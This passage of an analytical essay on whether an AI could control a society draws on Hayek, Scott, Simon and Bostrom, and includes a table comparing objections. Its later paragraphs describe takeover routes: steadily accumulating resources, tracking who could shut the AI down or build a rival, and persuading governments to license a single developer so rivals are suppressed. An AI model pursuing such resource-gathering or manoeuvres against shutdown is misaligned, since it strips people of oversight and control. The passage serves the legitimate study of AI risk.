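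The returns diminish because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a political forecast doubles every month, and the forecast is useless once the error passes about 32%. Someone who starts with an error of 1% can forecast five months ahead. Making the first measurement a thousand times as precise adds only ten months, so an AI with that precision can forecast 15 months ahead, and one with a million times the precision can forecast 25.

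Not everything is this hard to predict, and an AI doesn't have to foresee every step. A pilot can't forecast each gust of wind, but she can correct her course and still land in the right city. Money, computers and trusted contacts would also help an AI in almost any future, so an AI that gained more of them every year would be better prepared even for events it couldn't predict. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strong against a secret plan that depends on a long chain of events, but weaker against an AI that keeps accumulating resources and adjusts as it goes.

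People are also hard to predict because, unlike the wind, they can react to a forecast. If an AI announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their savings and make it fail. If it announces that a road will be clear, drivers may choose that road and congest it.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to the forecast. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can come true even if it changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a fifth of a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the forecast were 60%, she would get only 58%, but a forecast of 58.3% would come true.

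This works when many people each react a little, but it fails against one person determined to do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts. The AI could keep its forecast secret, but its actions might reveal it. Someone choosing between two escape routes could also toss a coin, and then no intelligence could guess the route more than half the time. Few people make important choices this way, but they would have a reason to if they knew an AI was trying to predict them.

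### Running a society, ruling it and being left alone

People who argue over whether one mind could control a society often mean different things by "control". The mind might run the society well, so that people are prosperous and get most of what they want. It might rule badly, keeping power while people go hungry. Or it might only stop society from interfering with it, and leave people to manage everything else. The objections are much stronger against some of these kinds of control than others.

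| Objection | Running it well | Ruling it badly | Stopping interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies may lack a common goal | Serious | Serious | Serious, since a dissenting copy could warn people |
| Knowledge is local and often unspoken | Very serious | Minor, since crude orders need few facts | Minor, except for what opponents hide |
| Long-range forecasts fail | Serious | Minor, since a ruler can react to events | Moderate, since new threats can come as a surprise |
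| People react to forecasts | Serious | Moderate, since force limits their choices | Serious, since opponents try to be unpredictable |

Hayek's argument is about running an economy well. Scott's cases show how little it protects people from a ruler whose goal is to keep control. Soviet collective farms were a disaster for harvests, but Scott observed that they let the state decide what peasants grew and take a large share of the grain. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, and the ruling family stayed in power. A ruler who doesn't mind such losses can govern with very poor information, as long as enough supporters remain loyal.

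Outside pressure usually limits bad rule. Bostrom points out that a badly governed state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or face invasion. A singleton would face none of these, so its mistakes could last much longer. But an AI that ruled badly enough could ruin the power stations and chip factories it depended on. It would have to keep at least those parts of the economy working until it could do without people.

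An AI would need even less knowledge to stop people from interfering with it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people hardly notice in daily life, because it only enforces a few background conditions. Such an AI could leave prices, farms and restaurants alone, so it wouldn't need the shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers. It would mainly need to know who could shut it down or build a rival. That list might be fairly short, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips or train the most capable models. It would grow if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train a rival.

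An AI might get much of the way towards this goal by persuading governments that safety required them to license a single developer. Officials would then suppress its rivals, perhaps believing they were protecting the public. But the AI would have to persuade every country that could build a rival, despite their conflicting interests, and do so again after each election. Meanwhile, its own developer would be training a replacement that might not share its aim.
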